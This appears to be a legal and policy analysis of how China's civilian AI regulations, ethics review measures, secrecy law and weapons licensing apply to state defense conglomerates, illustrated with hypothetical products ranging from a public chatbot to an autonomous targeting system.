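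The Chinese sentence is less clear than the translation. It can also mean that the rules apply to those who develop or use such products *in order to* serve the public. Zhong Lun leaned toward this narrower reading and thought the rules seemed not to cover internal use, research or use in production. If that reading is right, the final text mostly made explicit a limit that some lawyers already saw in the draft.

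Article 6 of the draft required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any generative AI service opened to the public, but Article 17 of the final measures requires them only for some services. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content, and the final text sets no deadline. The CAC also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, as the Library of Congress noted in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023).

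The change to Article 2 looks like a concession to business. According to *平衡与发展* (2023), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the CAC had listened to public comments, and the new wording relieved both model developers and companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their staff more productive. Nothing in the analysis suggests that the drafters had weapons in mind, so the exemption that benefits the defense conglomerates would probably exist without them.

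### What triggers assessment, filing and labeling

Under Article 17, a provider needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities." The phrase comes from an earlier CAC rule on online services where people can air opinions or organize, such as forums, chat groups and live streaming. The requirement depends on what a service might spread among the public, not on how capable the model is. A general chatbot open to everyone would almost certainly be covered.

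Guangzhou's filing guide for companies (广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引) describes three procedures:

- **Algorithm filing.** Within ten working days of launch, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The deadline comes from Article 24 of the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.
- **Model filing.** The provider of a generative AI service applies through the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application up to the CAC. The CAC publishes a number for each service it accepts.
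- **Registration.** A provider whose public service directly calls a model already on file registers the service instead.

These procedures are now routine. In January and February 2026, 48 services completed the filing and another 46 applications or functions completed registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

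App stores help enforce the rules. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. According to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), it told the developers that they lacked the permits required in China. This pressure works on products that need public distribution, but not on a command system that an institute delivers directly to the PLA without going through an app store.

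The CAC's rules on "deep synthesis," its term for generated or altered text, voices, images and video, took effect in January 2023. Article 19 applies the filing duty to firms that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. If a CETC institute supplied the voice generator for another company's popular video app, the institute might have to file even though it had no public users itself.

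Article 12 of the generative AI measures requires providers to label images, video and other output as the deep synthesis rules prescribe. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) summarizes the separate labeling measures that have added detail since September 2025. Under these measures, providers must tell users, in text, sound or an image, that AI generated the content. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms that distribute apps must check whether an app generates content and whether its labels are complete.

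Two more recent texts also apply to services offered to the public. Measures in force since July 2026 cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public a continuing emotional relationship. A provider needs a security assessment when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The measures do not cover customer service bots, question-answering services or work assistants. A draft from April 2026 would cover virtual presenters, actors and idols that serve the public online, and would require an on-screen notice throughout that the figure is a "digital human."

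Han Kun's survey lists seven sets of AI rules, including that draft. Six cover services to users or the public and the platforms that carry those services' output. The seventh, on ethics review, applies to institutions and companies that do AI work in China, whether or not they have public users.

### Military networks and state secrets in the parent laws

Article 1 of the generative AI measures lists the laws they are based on, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Both laws cover far more than public services and contain special provisions for military matters and state secrets.

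The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026, and renumbered many of its articles. Article 2 applies the law to building, running, maintaining and using networks anywhere in China. Article 78 defines a network as any system of computers or other devices that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information under set rules and programs, which includes a closed network inside a weapons institute.

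Article 80 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves the Central Military Commission (CMC) to regulate the security of military networks separately. Under Article 79, operators of networks that store or process state secrets must obey both the Cybersecurity Law and the laws and regulations on secrecy. Commentary from before 2026 cites these provisions as Articles 78 and 77.

Article 23 requires network operators to appoint someone responsible for security, guard against viruses and intrusions, and keep logs for at least six months. A conglomerate's institute with classified designs on its network still has these duties, and the secrecy rules add more. Article 9 makes the CAC the coordinator of cybersecurity work and its supervision, so on paper the CAC has some role in securing a company network that holds state secrets, but not a PLA network.

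The law does not define "military network". The PLA's command network clearly is one, but an institute's design network is harder to classify, because a company owns and runs it even if all its work is for the PLA. The safer reading is that such a network falls under Article 79 if it holds state secrets, unless the CMC's rules cover it.

The amendment also added Article 20, the law's only article dedicated to AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives companies no specific duties and does not mention military AI.

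Article 54 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, leaves the CMC to draw up measures for protecting military data "on the basis of this law" (依据本法). Article 80 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers military networks, has no such phrase. Civilian law therefore constrains the CMC slightly more on military data than on military networks, though the CMC writes the rules for both.

Article 53 of the Data Security Law provides that the Secrecy Law and other laws and regulations "apply" (适用) to data that involve state secrets. Its next paragraph, on statistics, archives and personal information, uses "must also comply" (还应当遵守). The contrast suggests that secrecy law replaces the ordinary data rules for state secrets rather than adding to them. But Article 53 does not expressly exempt state secrets from the rest of the Data Security Law, so a lawyer could argue that both sets of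 rules apply.

Article 19 of the State Council's Network Data Security Regulations (网络数据安全管理条例), in force since January 2025, requires companies that provide generative AI services to protect their training data and manage the risks of processing it. Under Article 63, the Secrecy Law and related rules govern work involving state secrets or "work secrets," a separate category of protected official information. Other national rules govern "core data," the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law. Classified radar recordings collected to train a recognition model would therefore fall mainly under secrecy law.

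These clauses all concern protecting networks and data. None sets an accuracy standard for target-recognition models or specifies when a person must approve an attack. If the legislature repealed Article 80, the CAC would gain some authority over how the PLA secures its computers but would still have no rule on how it uses AI in combat.

The military clauses are also harder to change than Article 2 of the generative AI measures, because they are in statutes, which only the legislature can amend. The CAC and its six partners could rewrite Article 2 themselves, and in 2023 they took only three months to turn the draft measures into the final text. A more ambitious CAC might therefore extend its rules to internal company tools if its partners agreed, but it could not take over the security of military networks in the same way.

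### The three products under each rule

The closest known products to the chatbot example are for organizations, though a real filing by a conglomerate's subsidiary would be the best basis for it. On June 9, 2023, a CETC subsidiary launched Xiaoke, a generative model meant to digitize government bodies and companies (TechNode, *CETC unveils advanced generative AI model*, 2023).

CETC also controls Taiji Computer (太极股份), a listed software company. Taiji's annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), describes a "digital employee" platform built on a leading Chinese language model, with assistants for office work and for answering questions about documents. Taiji names the military industry, government and companies as the intended customers. It separately lists a NORINCO subsidiary, Liaoshen Industries Group, among its new clients for digital services, but does not specify what Liaoshen bought.

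Neither TechNode's article nor Taiji's description of the platform mentions a CAC filing. If the products are available only to organizations, they may not need one. The chatbot in the comparison below is therefore hypothetical.

| Rule | Public chatbot | Internal design assistant | PLA command system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, Article 2 | Apply | Do not apply while only the company's staff use it | Do not apply |
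| Security assessment and filing, Article 17 | Almost certainly necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Recommendation algorithm rules | Apply | Do not apply, as it is not an internet information service | Do not apply, for the same reason |
| Deep synthesis and labeling rules | Visible and hidden labels | No duty to label | No duty to label |
| Humanlike interaction measures | Apply only if it offers continuing emotional interaction | Do not apply | Do not apply |
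| Draft digital-human measures | Would apply only if it appears as a virtual person | Would not apply | Would not apply |
| Cybersecurity Law | Applies | Applies, with secrecy law on top if the network holds state secrets | CMC sets the security rules for military networks |
| Data Security Law | Applies | Applies to ordinary data; secrecy law governs state secrets | CMC sets the rules for military data; secrecy law governs state secrets |

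The CAC has real power over the conglomerate's chatbot. Under Article 19 of the generative AI measures, the company must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works if the authorities ask. Article 21 lets them issue warnings, order corrections and, if the company refuses, suspend the service. Article 19 also requires inspectors to protect any state secrets they learn, so the company could not assume that secrecy would keep inspectors out. A careful company would keep sensitive material away from a public chatbot.

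The paperwork would depend on how the conglomerate obtains the model. Registration should be enough if the chatbot sends users' questions to a model that another company has already filed. If the conglomerate downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it itself, the result is arguably a new model, and the CAC would probably expect the conglomerate to file it.

None of these requirements apply to the design assistant while it is used only inside the company. If an aircraft institute fine-tunes a downloaded model on decades of its own test reports, the generative AI measures do not restrict which reports it uses, and nobody has to tell the CAC that the assistant exists. If the conglomerate then sold the assistant to institutes in other groups, the measures might apply, because it is unsettled whether organizations count as the public. Taiji's business is close to this second case.

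If the institute used DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek would be the provider, and Article 14 would require it to warn, restrict or cut off a user it found engaging in illegal activity. DeepSeek could not do this to a user running a downloaded copy of the model.

The CAC can still influence such a model before the institute downloads it. A developer that offers its model to the public has to follow Article 7 on training data and Article 4 on prohibited content, and it may train the model to refuse certain requests. An open-weight copy could keep that behavior at a weapons institute, but the institute's engineers can weaken or remove it with further training.

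The command system is outside the generative AI measures because the public cannot use it. The recommendation rules don't cover it either, even though the algorithms they list include ones for scheduling and decision-making, which is much of what command software does. Those rules apply to companies that use algorithms to push internet information to users, which a closed military network doesn't do.

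The applicable security rules could change during the system's life. While CETC engineers build it on an institute's network, Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law probably governs the network and secrecy law governs the classified data. Once the PLA runs the system on its own network, the CMC is responsible for that network's security under Article 80.

The conglomerate would not need to file the command system even if it built in the model behind its already filed chatbot. The Guangzhou guide describes model filing as a procedure for putting a generative AI service online. The chatbot would remain on file, and the CAC's record would not show the model's second use.

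### The AI law in preparation

A general AI law could change what is covered. China has no national AI law, but the government has promised several times in 2026 to speed up work on one. Justice Minister He Rong said at the annual legislative session that officials would accelerate research on AI legislation that year. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, promised on July 31 to speed up the legislative process for an AI Law. 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* adds that he wanted people to direct the development of AI.

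Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the fullest statement at a press conference on November 3. According to Caixin, she said the government would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and on legislation covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. It would also set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. She gave no date, and the remarks Caixin quotes do not mention military AI.

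Scholars have been writing their own drafts, and a group at Zhejiang University released one in October 2026. Such drafts can influence officials but have no legal force. Caixin's report on the November announcement does not indicate whether the Zhejiang draft, or any internal government text, treats military AI separately.

The final AI law will probably leave military AI to the Central Military Commission (CMC). Both the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law left military matters to the CMC, and the PLA has no obvious reason to accept less in a law on AI. A clause like Article 80 of the Cybersecurity Law would let the CMC regulate military AI with no stated link to the civilian law. A clause like Article 54 of the Data Security Law would instead have the CMC base its rules on the AI law, so a general principle such as human control would at least be the starting point.

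If the law contained no military clause, its scope would determine whether it covered the command system. A law limited to services offered to the public, like the generative AI measures, would exclude the system without mentioning it. If the law instead applied to all development and use of AI in China, its wording would include the command system, and the State Council and the CMC would have to work out who enforced it.

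The new law is more likely to affect the design assistant. Standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems would cover development and testing, which Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts when no service is offered to the public. If the new law made such standards binding on companies' internal tools, a conglomerate might have to assess its unclassified engineering software even if its military systems stayed under the CMC.

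## How AI ethics review applies to defense companies

Research ethics review comes closer to covering weapons work than any other part of China's civilian AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's generative AI measures exempt systems that the public cannot use, but ethics review applies to the research itself, so a company may need it even for a model used only on its own network. In 2023 the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission joined nine civilian bodies in issuing the general rules for ethics review.

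Article 103 of the Science and Technology Progress Law, in force since January 2022, makes ethics review a legal duty. According to China Daily's English version, *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), research institutions, universities, companies and public institutions must all set up a review mechanism and put their research through it. This covers a conglomerate's institutes whatever their legal form. Article 116 leaves "other matters" of defense science to the State Council and the Central Military Commission (CMC). The word "other" suggests that the law itself applies to defense research and that the two bodies may add their own rules.

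The system's design comes from a policy document that the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued in March 2022, which CSET translated as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Each industry's overseer supervises the organizations that belong to it, and MOST runs the secretariat of a national ethics commission.

The 2022 document does not mention the military. Under its principles, researchers should avoid threats to people's physical safety as far as possible, and nobody may carry out research that harms human life. Taken literally, these principles would rule out most of what NORINCO makes, so they were probably not written with weapons in mind.

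### The 2023 measures

The *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (科技伦理审查办法（试行）, 2023) took effect on December 1, 2023. Approval by the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission gives them some weight with the military. But the covering notice went to provincial departments, State Council departments and other "relevant units," and names no PLA body among the recipients.

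Article 2 covers research on people and laboratory animals, as well as other research that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. It has no exemption for defense. A targeting system affects life and health, though a company could argue that the drafters meant the side effects of research, not a weapon's intended effects.

Under Article 3, those responsible for a review that involves national security or state secrets must handle it 依法依规, "in accordance with laws and regulations." This affects how a committee reviews a secret project but does not exempt it from review. Article 8 forbids committee members to disclose state secrets they learn during a review, which suggests that committees are expected to review secret work.

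Under Article 4, an organization that works in AI must have an ethics committee if its research involves ethically "sensitive" fields. The measures do not define "sensitive," so an institute that develops software for tracking aircraft could argue that its work is ordinary engineering and does not require a committee.

Most reviews end with the organization's own committee. For research with larger ethical risks, Articles 25 to 33 add expert reconsideration (专家复核), a second review by a panel that the organization does not appoint. MOST publishes the list of activities that need this second review. Item 7 is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health, which could include both self-driving cars and air-defense systems that pick their own targets.

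The organization applies for expert reconsideration to its province or to the "relevant industry competent department" (相关行业主管部门), which Article 52 defines as a department of the State Council. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates this as a State Council "ministry," which seems to exclude SASTIND, an administration under MIIT. But 部门 is broader than "ministry," so SASTIND could qualify. No part of the CMC could qualify, which means that its Science and Technology Commission co-issued a procedure that gives it no role in expert reconsideration.

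The department convenes at least five experts, none of them from the committee that first approved the project. They check whether the committee followed the rules and whether its opinion is reasonable. Under Article 29, a reasonable opinion takes account of the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science, so a panel could consider a weapon's military value. The organization's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. It normally checks on the project at least every six months.

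MOST learns about individual projects mainly through a national registration platform. An organization must register a new ethics committee within 30 days, including its members, charter and working rules (Article 43). It must register a listed project within 30 days of approval, including the work plan and review results (Article 44), and submit annual reports by March 31 (Article 45). These articles have no separate procedure for secret projects, so a company with a classified plan has only the general wording of Article 3 for guidance.

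Article 54 also lets an industry overseer's special provisions on ethics committees or ethics review override the measures, as long as they conform to the measures' "spirit" (精神). SASTIND could therefore, in principle, write its own rules for weapons research. The measures do not specify who decides whether such rules conform, but Article 55 makes MOST responsible for interpreting the text.

### The AI measures of March 2026

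On March 20, 2026, ten civilian bodies issued the *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）, 2026), which took effect the same day. In its explanation of the measures, MIIT's science and technology department (2026) describes the 2023 measures as the common basis for all fields and the new ones as a more detailed version for AI. The 2023 measures remain in force and apply to anything the AI measures do not cover.

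GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists MIIT, MOST, the CAC, the central bank and the state planning commission among the measures' issuers, but not the CMC's commission. The August 2025 draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), had eleven issuers, also with no military body among them. The simplest explanation is that MIIT wrote the measures for the AI industry, though none of the published texts gives a reason.

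| | 2023 general measures | 2026 AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the text | MOST | MIIT, with other departments |
| Military issuer | CMC Science and Technology Commission | None |
| Secret projects | Handled under the applicable laws (Article 3) | No clause of their own, so the 2023 clause applies |
| Where a central state company seeks expert reconsideration | Its province or its industry's overseer | Its competent department (Article 22) |
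| An overseer's special provisions | Prevail if they conform to the spirit of the measures (Article 54) | The same (Article 35) |
| Highly autonomous decision systems | On the list for expert reconsideration | On the list for expert reconsideration |

Article 22 makes the biggest difference to the conglomerates. They and other central state companies apply "directly" (直接) to the relevant competent department for expert reconsideration, while most other companies apply to their province.

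The Chinese text does not name the department. For a weapon, SASTIND or its parent ministry, MIIT, is more likely than SASAC, which owns the companies but does not regulate technology. The phrase could conceivably mean SASAC because it omits the word "industry" that the 2023 measures used. MIIT already has a science ethics committee and an expert group of its own.

Article 22 does not mention subsidiaries either. One of CETC's institutes in Nanjing might apply through its parent company, or to Jiangsu province if officials treated it as a local organization. For classified work, applying through the parent company is more plausible because it would involve fewer people without clearance.

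The AI measures also set out in more detail what a committee should examine. Under Article 15, the committee considers whether a model can cope with open environments, extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control it and intervene in its basic operation, and whether logs allow people to trace what happened at each stage. These criteria suit a targeting system well, since jamming and bad weather are normal in combat. But the article has no criterion for distinguishing soldiers from civilians and does not specify when a person must approve an attack.

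Official announcements suggest that the drafters had civilian problems in mind. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) mentions bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation," a term usually used for how delivery platforms treat their workers. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), published a month later, gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted a trial of the new system.

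### A targeting project, step by step

Suppose a NORINCO institute wants to develop software for an uncrewed vehicle with a gun. The software finds tanks in camera and radar data, ranks them and aims the gun. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, it may fire without confirmation. The PLA pays for the work, and the details are state secrets. No review of such a project is public, so the steps below apply the text of the measures to this invented case.

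The project leader first assesses the ethical risks and, if the project falls under the measures, applies to the institute's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithm, data sources, test methods, funding and expected use, nearly all of which would be secret for this vehicle.

The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and someone from outside the organization. The outside member would need security clearance and might well come from another defense institute. If the institute has no suitable committee, it can ask a service center, a type of outside reviewer that the AI measures introduced, to do the review. Only a center with cleared staff could take on this project.

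At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree. The committee normally has 30 days to decide whether to approve the project, refuse it, or send it back for changes and another review. An unofficial translation, Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), calls the last outcome "approval after modification", but the Chinese, 修改后再审, means that the revised project must be reviewed again.

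The same committee decides whether the project is on the list for expert reconsideration. Neither set of measures defines "highly autonomous," which gives the institute a good deal of influence over that decision. The committee could hardly avoid applying the term to a vehicle that can fire without its operator. But if the engineers removed that function and required the operator to confirm every shot, the committee might conclude that the list did not apply. The review would then end inside the institute, even though the software still found, ranked and aimed at targets.

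If the vehicle keeps the function, NORINCO applies for expert reconsideration to its competent department, probably SASTIND. On a panel of five, four experts would have to agree, and the panel would normally have another 30 days. SASTIND might be able to avoid convening a panel, because Article 34 of the 2023 measures waives expert reconsideration where the state already requires official approval for an activity and makes ethical compliance a condition of it. SASTIND could add such a condition to its own approvals for weapons research.

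After the committee's final approval, the institute has 30 days to register the project on the national platform. The work plan is a state secret, and the platform also serves ordinary universities and companies. Unless the platform has a secure channel for classified files, uploading the plan would probably break secrecy law, which Article 3 requires the institute to follow. The institute would more likely send its report to SASTIND or leave the project off the platform.

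### Whether MOST would see the project

MOST would therefore probably never see the targeting project, and NORINCO's own overseer would judge it. This is an inference from the rules on competent departments, secrecy and registration, and no published case confirms it.

The overseer would probably also deal with violations. Under Article 49 of the 2023 measures, an organization's superior department investigates when the organization or its head is under suspicion. Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law allows the "competent administrative department" to stop the research, recover public money and bar the organization from publicly funded projects for a time. For a weapon, that department is again likely to be SASTIND, which has little reason to stop a vehicle that the PLA has ordered.

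The opposite reading is also reasonable. Neither set of measures exempts defense, and the rule against disclosing state secrets implies that committees will review some secret work. Special provisions can replace the ordinary procedure only if an overseer has issued them. MOST is also responsible for the overall guidance of ethics oversight nationwide, and Article 30 of the AI measures requires it and the competent departments to share registration information. On this reading, the institute would have to register the vehicle through a secure channel, and cleared officials at MOST could read the file.

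The CMC commission's signature on the 2023 measures also supports this reading, since it suggests the military accepted ethics review for at least some research. But the signature may have had little to do with weapons. Four of the seven items on the 2023 list concern biology or medicine, including research on human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants. The PLA has its own hospitals and medical universities, so the commission had a reason to sign regardless of its views on targeting software.

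The opposite reading is more convincing on whether the institute must have a review than on who controls the result. Even if MOST received the file, it would have no vote on the vehicle, because the committee and the expert panel make the decisions. It could exert influence only indirectly, by interpreting the 2023 measures or working with MIIT to change the list.

MOST has much more information about civilian research, including work later used in weapons. Suppose the institute first developed its recognition software for driverless trucks in an unclassified, MOST-funded program. If the software was on the list, its plan would go on the platform, and MOST could investigate violations as the program's manager. Adapting the software for a gun would change the ethical risks, and Article 20 would require the project leader to report the change to the committee. But the new project would be classified,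 so MOST's file might still cover only the software's use in trucks.

### Ethics committees and separate defense rules

No AI ethics committee has come to light at CETC, and it is unclear whether NORINCO, AVIC, CASC or CASIC has one. The 2023 measures require organizations to register their committees but do not require MOST to publish the register, so a committee could exist with little public trace. But Article 3 requires openness about review systems and procedures, so a company that reviews its civilian AI should have made some of its rules public.

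A committee would not guarantee a thorough review. Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, surveyed 313 Chinese organizations that do research. They found some progress but also incomplete rules and ineffective reviews, and concluded that companies in particular urgently needed to improve. The survey was not about defense companies. Secrecy would probably make reviews harder at those companies, because fewer outsiders can sit on a committee.

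The trial that MIIT announced in May 2026 may also reveal little about the conglomerates. It starts in provinces and cities with national AI pilot zones, but under Article 22, central state companies do not go through the provinces for expert reconsideration.

No separate ethics rules for defense or military research are publicly known. Such rules may still exist, because the military does not publish all its regulations, and Article 116 of the Science and Technology Progress Law lets the State Council and the CMC make rules for defense science. If they have made ethics rules, the targeting project might never go through the civilian procedure. Otherwise, the civilian procedure applies by default, and the institute must have the project reviewed, starting with its own committee.

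## What makes a program classified and who controls it

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) would probably never see NORINCO's targeting project, mainly because the project is secret. The PLA would still supervise the institute by writing the requirements and testing the result, SASTIND by licensing the work, and secrecy officials by inspecting the computers. These supervisors' published duties mostly concern performance, production capacity and leaks.

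A classified program is a project that includes information that is legally a state secret, which only cleared people and organizations may know. Chinese law classifies individual "matters" (事项) rather than whole projects, and much of a classified program can be ordinary engineering. For an armed uncrewed vehicle, the range at which the software recognizes a tank might be secret while the engine and tires are not.

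### How a matter becomes a state secret

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, a state secret must bear on national security and interests, be designated through the legal procedure, and be known only to a limited group for a limited time. Military usefulness alone is not enough, but the range of subjects that can qualify is very wide. The legislature revised the law in February 2024, effective May 1, and Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept the old definition.

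| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum period | State bodies that can assign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Particularly serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and larger cities |
| Secret (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | Central, provincial and larger cities |

The Central Military Commission (CMC) decides which military subjects are secret and at what level. For other subjects, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection decides, alone or with other central bodies. This administration is also the office of the Party's secrecy commission. The resulting lists give the secrecy level, duration and permitted readers for each kind of matter, and the lists themselves can be secret.

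Inside an organization, the employee handling a matter proposes a classification level, and the head, or someone the head has designated, approves it. The administration's *Provisions on the Administration of State Secret Classification* (国家秘密定密管理规定, 2025) distinguish original from derivative classification. Original classification applies to a new secret and requires legal authority. Derivative classification applies to work based on an existing secret, and any organization handling that secret can do it.

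A weapons institute probably relies mostly on derivative classification. If the PLA marks a requirement as highly secret, the institute gives the same level to a design that spells out the requirement. A state body can also delegate original classification to a contractor for specific matters, normally for up to five years. The institute makes many of the daily decisions, but within limits the military has set.

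Access to a secret must be limited to the fewest people the work allows, and to named individuals where possible. An outside organization needs the consent of whoever first classified the matter to get access. For example, if the PLA had classified a NORINCO project, an official from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) with a security clearance would still need the PLA's consent to read NORINCO's file on it.

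The 2015 *Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy* (科学技术保密规定) put MOST in charge of science and technology secrecy nationwide, but let other central bodies manage secrecy in their own industries. That leaves room for SASTIND to do so for the defense industry.

A civilian agency could contest a classification it thought was wrong, but the process would be slow. Under the 2024 implementing regulations of the State Secrets Law, an organization that disagrees with a classification first asks the original classifier to change it and can then go to the secrecy administration. Until there is a decision, everyone must apply the highest level either side has proposed. The procedure may not work against the PLA, because Article 63 of the law leaves the military's own secrecy rules to the CMC.

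### The secrecy qualification and the weapons license

A company that develops or makes weapons needs a secrecy qualification (保密资质), which shows that it can protect secret information. The secrecy administration or its local counterparts grant it, sometimes together with other departments. The company must normally have existed for at least a year and have had no leak in the past year, and its staff on secret work must be Chinese nationals. It may not pass all or part of a secret contract to a company that lacks the right qualification.

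Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Control lists three holders of the top grade as examples: the CASC factory that built the DF-4 intercontinental missile, a CASC institute for inertial navigation, and CETC's 33rd Institute, which works on electromagnetic protection.

SASTIND issues a separate license for weapons research and production. Under the *Regulations on the Administration of Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Licensing* (2008), a company needs this license for any activity listed in an official catalogue, unless the State Council and the CMC approve an exception. The *Measures for the Implementation of Weaponry Research and Production Licensing* (2010) limit the requirement to complete weapons, their systems and specially made parts, and exempt theoretical and basic research. An institute that builds the control system for a drone swarm would probably need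 a license, but a team studying the mathematics of swarms might not.

The license lasts five years. SASTIND handles the more important class of applications, and provincial defense industry offices review the rest. The 2010 measures also had the PLA's General Armament Department review applications alongside SASTIND and send military representatives to join site inspections. The department's successor, the Equipment Development Department, has presumably taken over this role.

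The PLA also keeps its own list of qualified equipment suppliers. Private companies go through the same system. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 Chinese document that CSET translated, describes permits that vary with the secrecy and sensitivity of the contract.

The published conditions for the secrecy qualification do not cover how the company's software behaves. SASTIND could conceivably add an AI requirement to the weapons license. But a license covers a type of work for five years, so it would be a clumsy way to control one model that engineers update every month.

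### From the PLA's requirement to acceptance

NORINCO's armed vehicle would begin with a PLA requirement, which the contract would turn into figures the institute must meet. The buyer must also set the secrecy level, check NORINCO's qualification and sign a secrecy agreement.

During development, the PLA supervises the work through military representatives stationed at the supplier or in the supplier's region. The 2010 regulations on weapons quality (武器装备质量管理条例), issued by the State Council and the CMC, require these representatives to monitor quality throughout development and production. The regulations also require independent testing of software that affects a weapon's performance or safety, which clearly includes an AI targeting program.

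Rules that the CMC issued in 2022 (军队装备试验鉴定规定), which are public only in summary, divide formal testing into several stages. Performance tests come first, followed by an appraisal of whether the design meets its specification. The PLA then runs operational tests under conditions closer to combat and decides whether to approve the weapon for service. Assessment continues after units receive the weapon.

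| Stage | Who leads | How they could check the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | PLA | Set maximum error rates and say when a person must approve a shot |
| Contract | PLA and NORINCO | Make those limits conditions of payment |
| Development | NORINCO, with military representatives watching | Inspect training data, test records and every change to the model |
| Performance tests | PLA testers | Try unfamiliar targets, bad weather, decoys and jamming |
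| Operational tests | PLA testers and units | See whether soldiers notice and correct its mistakes |
| Acceptance | Military representatives | Confirm that each vehicle carries the version that passed |
| Service | PLA units | Report failures and retest after updates |

These are opportunities for checks and don't show what the PLA does in practice. The PLA has also revised its rules on equipment research. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) reports that the new rules have 49 articles in eight chapters, took effect on March 1, 2025, and cover quality control, acceptance, safety and confidentiality. According to Naval Technology, the defense ministry gave no firm details beyond a summary of this kind, so the articles could contain strict AI requirements or none.

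Testing AI is harder than testing a gun barrel because rare errors take many trials to find. If the vehicle identifies every target correctly in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 1 percent. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and retraining the model can invalidate it.

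### Military standards and the PLA's own doubts about AI

Chinese military standards, which have the prefix GJB, give developers and buyers a common technical basis. One, GJB 5000B, grades how well a supplier manages software development. A supplier can follow a disciplined process and still train a network that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. None of the published rules above sets a minimum for an AI system's accuracy or its resistance to deception. Many GJB standards are not public, so an unpublished one may set such a minimum.

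Civilian AI standards could apply to weapons work under a 1984 rule. Article 4 of the State Council and CMC's measures on military standards requires military developers to follow any national standard that can meet military needs. A national standard for testing image recognition in poor visibility might qualify. But the article does not specify who decides whether a standard meets military needs, and a company would have little reason to apply one that the PLA had not put in the contract.

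Chinese defense experts have written about weak testing. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles that describe problems with collecting military data, evaluating AI systems and setting military standards for them. These articles predate the complaints about DeepSeek's models. A weapon that attacks the wrong target is bad for the PLA, so its commanders have reason to demand reliability whatever China has promised abroad.

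That incentive works only if the inspectors do their jobs. On August 24, 2026, the PLA posted a notice on its procurement website asking suppliers, bidding agencies, evaluation experts and military personnel to report suspected corruption in Rocket Force purchasing. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, interprets the notice as a sign that Beijing is dissatisfied with its efforts to clean up the force. The PLA had posted similar requests about the air force in December 2025 and the cyberspace force in August 2024.

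The institute also mentions unverified allegations of missile silo doors that did not work and missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If the allegations are true, inspectors missed these faults. Weak inspection would matter even more for AI, because a neural network that fails only in fog is harder to spot than a bad silo door.

### A civilian model on a secret network

If a CETC institute copies an open-weight DeepSeek model onto a secret network, the downloaded parameters remain public, because Article 29 of the 2025 classification rules forbids classifying anything already lawfully public. The users' questions, the model's answers and the system's purpose can still be secret.

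Fine-tuning on secret data makes the legal position less clear. Derivative classification covers work that summarizes, compiles or refines an existing secret. Parameters trained on secret radar recordings arguably do this, though in a form that nobody can read. Language models can also repeat passages of their training text. The 2025 rules do not mention trained models, but a careful institute would treat the new parameters as secret and not share the improved model with DeepSeek.

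Civilian officials would have inspected the network itself. Before an institute uses a secret network, a body set up or authorized by the secrecy administration must test it, and the local secrecy department must approve it. A top-secret network needs a risk assessment every year, and other secret networks need one at least every two years. Changes in how the institute uses the network can require another.

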